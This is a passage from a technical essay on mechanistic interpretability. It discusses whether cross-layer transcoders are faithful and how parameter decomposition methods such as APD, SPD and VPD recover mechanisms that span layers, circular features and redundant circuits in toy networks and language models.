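Σ_(m>ℓ) ‖D_(ℓ→m)‖² / Σ_(m≥ℓ) ‖D_(ℓ→m)‖²

In late layers, features that closely match individual MLP neurons form a distinct group. They send about half of their weight to later layers, while features that don't match a neuron typically send more than 80%. The more closely a feature matches a neuron, the less it writes to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer.

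The 80% figure is not very striking, because a feature near the start of a model has many later layers to write to. At the layers tested, a feature that wrote equally to every available layer would send between 75% and 96% of its weight to later layers. The unmatched features therefore spread their weight roughly as they would if they had no preference for their own layer, which makes the features that resemble neurons the unusual group.

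*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared how quickly each output changes with each input in an MLP and in a per-layer transcoder. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, and features that match neurons accounted for almost all of it. The remaining features alone reached only 0.05. If the same is true of CLTs, the features that write most to later layers are also those that correspond least to what the MLP does. The paper therefore suggests that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but calls the investigation preliminary. It combines evidence from two kinds of dictionary and doesn't intervene on the CLTs' features.

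Arithmetic is a better test because Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add. Per-layer transcoders at the same layer contain features that closely match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders therefore recovered part of a known circuit, largely through features that duplicate its neurons.

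We could use the same model to check whether a CLT skips steps. When Llama works out which month comes six months after August, it first computes 14 and later converts it to February. A faithful graph should contain that sum. If the graph ran straight from "August" and "six" to "February", we would know which step was missing and at which layer to look for it.

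## Would decomposing the weights avoid both problems?

Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and transcoders all describe a model's activity as sums of directions. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for parameter components that add up to it. A component can include weights from several layers, and it can read from and write to a whole plane. In principle, this suits both circular features and features that several layers compute together. But researchers have recovered computations shared between layers only in toy networks, and nobody seems to have recovered a circular feature.

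The approach assumes that a network doesn't use all of its machinery on every input. Braun and colleagues use the fact that the sky is blue as an example. Many neurons in different layers may help to store this fact, but one change to the weights should remove it. That change should alter the output only on prompts that depend on the fact.

### Components that add up to the weights

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of components P_c, each as large as the network's whole weight vector θ. It trains them with three losses:

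L_faithful = MSE(θ, Σ_c P_c)

L_minimal = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

L_simple = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_(l,m) |λ_(c,l,m)|^p

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on input x. It adds up the k most important components to get κ(x), runs the network with only those weights, and measures the difference D between that output and the original network's output.

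In the simplicity loss, s_c(x) is 1 for the components used on input x and 0 for the rest, and the λs are the singular values of a component's matrix at layer l. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is how many independent directions it can transmit. With p between 0 and 1, the loss pushes most of the singular values to zero, so each component involves few directions and few layers.

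Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks small enough for them to work out the right answer beforehand. One network stored five features in a plane, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. APD found one component for each feature, pointing in the right direction but about 10% too short.

The most relevant test used a network with 100 inputs, mostly zero, that had to output x + ReLU(x) for each. It had only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers, and learned to compute each function with several neurons. APD found components that each computed one function using neurons from both layers, though more components handled two functions than in a version with all 50 neurons in one layer. In the one-layer version, deleting half of the components hurt performance little if those for the active inputs were kept, and a lot otherwise.

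This network resembles the scattered AND, except that training produced the arrangement. But Braun and colleagues couldn't establish whether its solution depends on sparse inputs, as computation in superposition should.

### Rank-one pieces and random masks

APD is too expensive for a language model, since every component is as large as the model. It also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, and k is hard to choose without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Their method (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

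W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along v_c and writes along u_c. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, describing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

A small learned network predicts each piece's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on the current input. Training then multiplies the piece by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number from 0 to 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and the output should be the same regardless. A separate penalty keeps the importances low.

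The weekday heptagon shows what the random masks add. Suppose a weight matrix moves each day to the next by rotating the plane 51.4 degrees. We could build seven components, each of which reads one day and writes the next. They add up to 3.5 times the rotation, so we include an eighth component equal to −2.5 times the rotation. On Monday, we can then delete every component except Monday's and still get Tuesday. This lookup table adds up to the right weights and needs only one component per input, even though the model has no separate mechanism for each day.

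Random masks expose this lookup table because they sometimes leave Tuesday's piece on when the input is Monday. The output is then 1.47 times as long as it should be and points 19 degrees past Tuesday. Two pieces that read along perpendicular axes and together make up the rotation would pass this test, because the model needs both on almost every day. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues make the same argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a more extreme lookup table with one component for every training example.

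In an experiment close to this case, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes the plane through unchanged, into the pentagon network. APD failed on this network, but SPD split the pentagon's own matrix into five pieces, one per feature, and the identity matrix into only two, enough to cover the plane. SPD therefore distinguished five independent features that share a plane from one operation on the whole plane.

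#### Joining pieces from different layers

SPD also recovered the 100 functions in the two-layer network, and 102 functions in a version with 51 neurons in three layers. APD had split the MLPs' output matrices into about one component per function. In SPD's decomposition, however, every piece of these matrices was important on every input, which suggests that they form a single rank-50 component spanning both layers. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a poor choice of k.

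But every SPD piece belongs to one matrix in one layer, and the method doesn't join pieces automatically. The researchers could group them because they already knew which function each piece served. They say a network whose mechanisms are unknown would need a separate clustering method. SPD therefore saves memory by giving up the feature of APD that most directly addressed the single-layer problem.

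### Language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to attention. In a two-layer toy transformer that copies the token after an earlier marker, they recovered the expected two steps, one in each layer. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two pieces in the first MLP made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. With so little data, training the decomposition can create a new, smaller circuit in weights that the two sentences don't use. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training.

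In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues produced the first decomposition of a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. They used a successor to SPD called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the masks that do the most damage. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205.

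The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. For each set, the last column gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it itself had the same error.

| Weights used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

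The pieces preserve most of the model's behaviour, but the loss is substantial when only the supposedly important ones remain. A search for harmful masks made the outputs diverge from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and by 40 nats after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a search can exploit faint noise from circuits the model is hardly using. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that better training could achieve considerably more.

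VPD seems to avoid tiling. When the number of available pieces rose eightfold, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. VPD also predicted text better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for a given number of active parts. However, this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

Interventions support the interpretations of some individual pieces. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction eliminated most of that attention in several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single MLP piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose this example because the model seemed to have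 a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

These mediators span multiple attention heads but not multiple layers. VPD has a clustering step, which groups pieces that tend to be important at the same token position. This step can't detect links between pieces that work at different positions, though attention often requires such links. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune the clustering carefully and seldom used it, because most pieces were interpretable alone. The language-model results therefore provide little evidence about whether parameter decomposition can find a feature that several layers compute together.

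#### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found that VPD worked poorly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B, then asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. With VPD's pieces, it succeeded 20% of the time on Gemma and 22% on Qwen, where chance was 20%. With pieces from their own method, ASPD, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time. In Qwen, when they deleted the ASPD pieces linked to a chosen feature, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

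ASPD does this partly by learning from the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. But it also switches each piece on and off with one feature of a sparse dictionary, and it drops the masking losses and the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights. That brings back the assumption that parameter decomposition was supposed to remove. If the dictionary tiles a circle, ASPD's pieces will presumably tile it too.

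Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small and traced the circuit for the receiver-naming task through several layers. Removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit depends on. Their method scores how strongly one piece's output feeds the next, so it can follow a sequence of steps, but it doesn't merge pieces that build one feature in parallel.

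### What about circles?

Braun and colleagues expected APD to be able to find multi-dimensional mechanisms, but left this to future work. They applied it to a hand-coded network that computes a trigonometric function across layers, which isn't the same as calculating with angles. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) analyses a transformer trained on modular addition, but it finds new directions for the model's activations rather than decomposing its weights. He and colleagues saw a single frequency in each neuron's weights, but they used a Fourier transform, which describes any pattern in sines and cosines. A parameter decomposition would have to discover the pattern itself.

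Modular addition may also be a difficult test. Minimality separates two mechanisms only if some inputs require one and not the other. A network that adds with five frequencies uses most or all of them on every sum, so a decomposition might return the whole calculation as one large component, much as SPD did with the output matrices in the toy networks. In a language model, a decomposition should at least separate the addition circuit as a whole from the rest of the model, because most text involves no addition.

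Even a correct component would leave part of the calculation unexplained, because networks multiply or double angles in their non-linear steps, and parameter decomposition leaves those steps as they are. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show which pieces influence which, but not the function that connects them.

### Is the simplest decomposition the one the model uses?

The case for parameter decomposition is that it stays within the original architecture. A transcoder can implement a computation that the model couldn't perform, but any combination of weight components is a possible setting of the model's own weights. This rules out some mechanisms that the model doesn't use, but not all of them, since the lookup table for weekdays is also a possible setting of those weights.

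The loss determines what counts as simple, and the current losses favour single layers. SPD's penalty counts a function once if one piece in one layer can compute it, but twice if the same computation takes a piece in each of two layers. APD's penalty on rank has a similar bias. Both groups of researchers acknowledge this and would like a measure that doesn't depend on how a network divides its work between layers, but they don't have one. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Some of VPD's pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input along the piece's reading direction was positive or negative.

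The results also depend on settings. SPD is much less sensitive to them than APD, but if the penalty on importance is too strong, it splits the toy networks' output matrices by function, as APD did. The reconstruction error rises when this happens, which gives some warning. SPD's results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting point, which weakens the best evidence that weight decomposition can recover computations that span layers. Braun and colleagues suggest that interference in very small networks made APD more fragile, and report fewer problems with larger toy models.

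Redundancy is harder to handle. Suppose two attention heads each add 10 logits to the right answer, and only one other answer is possible. If one head is removed, the right answer's probability is still 0.99995. A decomposition can therefore keep one head's mechanism and leave the other in the remainder, the part of the weights that no piece accounts for. Masking won't reveal the omission, because changing the strength of the second mechanism hardly affects the output while the first is on.

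*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy transformer with deliberate redundancy, where the decomposition missed many attention pieces that had an equivalent in the remainder. It also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in a decomposition limited to CSS, the language for styling web pages, but not in one limited to Python data-analysis code. This is a serious weakness for features that several layers compute. If two layers each write a full copy of a feature, the decomposition with the fewest pieces may show only one copy, and a researcher would conclude that the feature belongs to a single layer.
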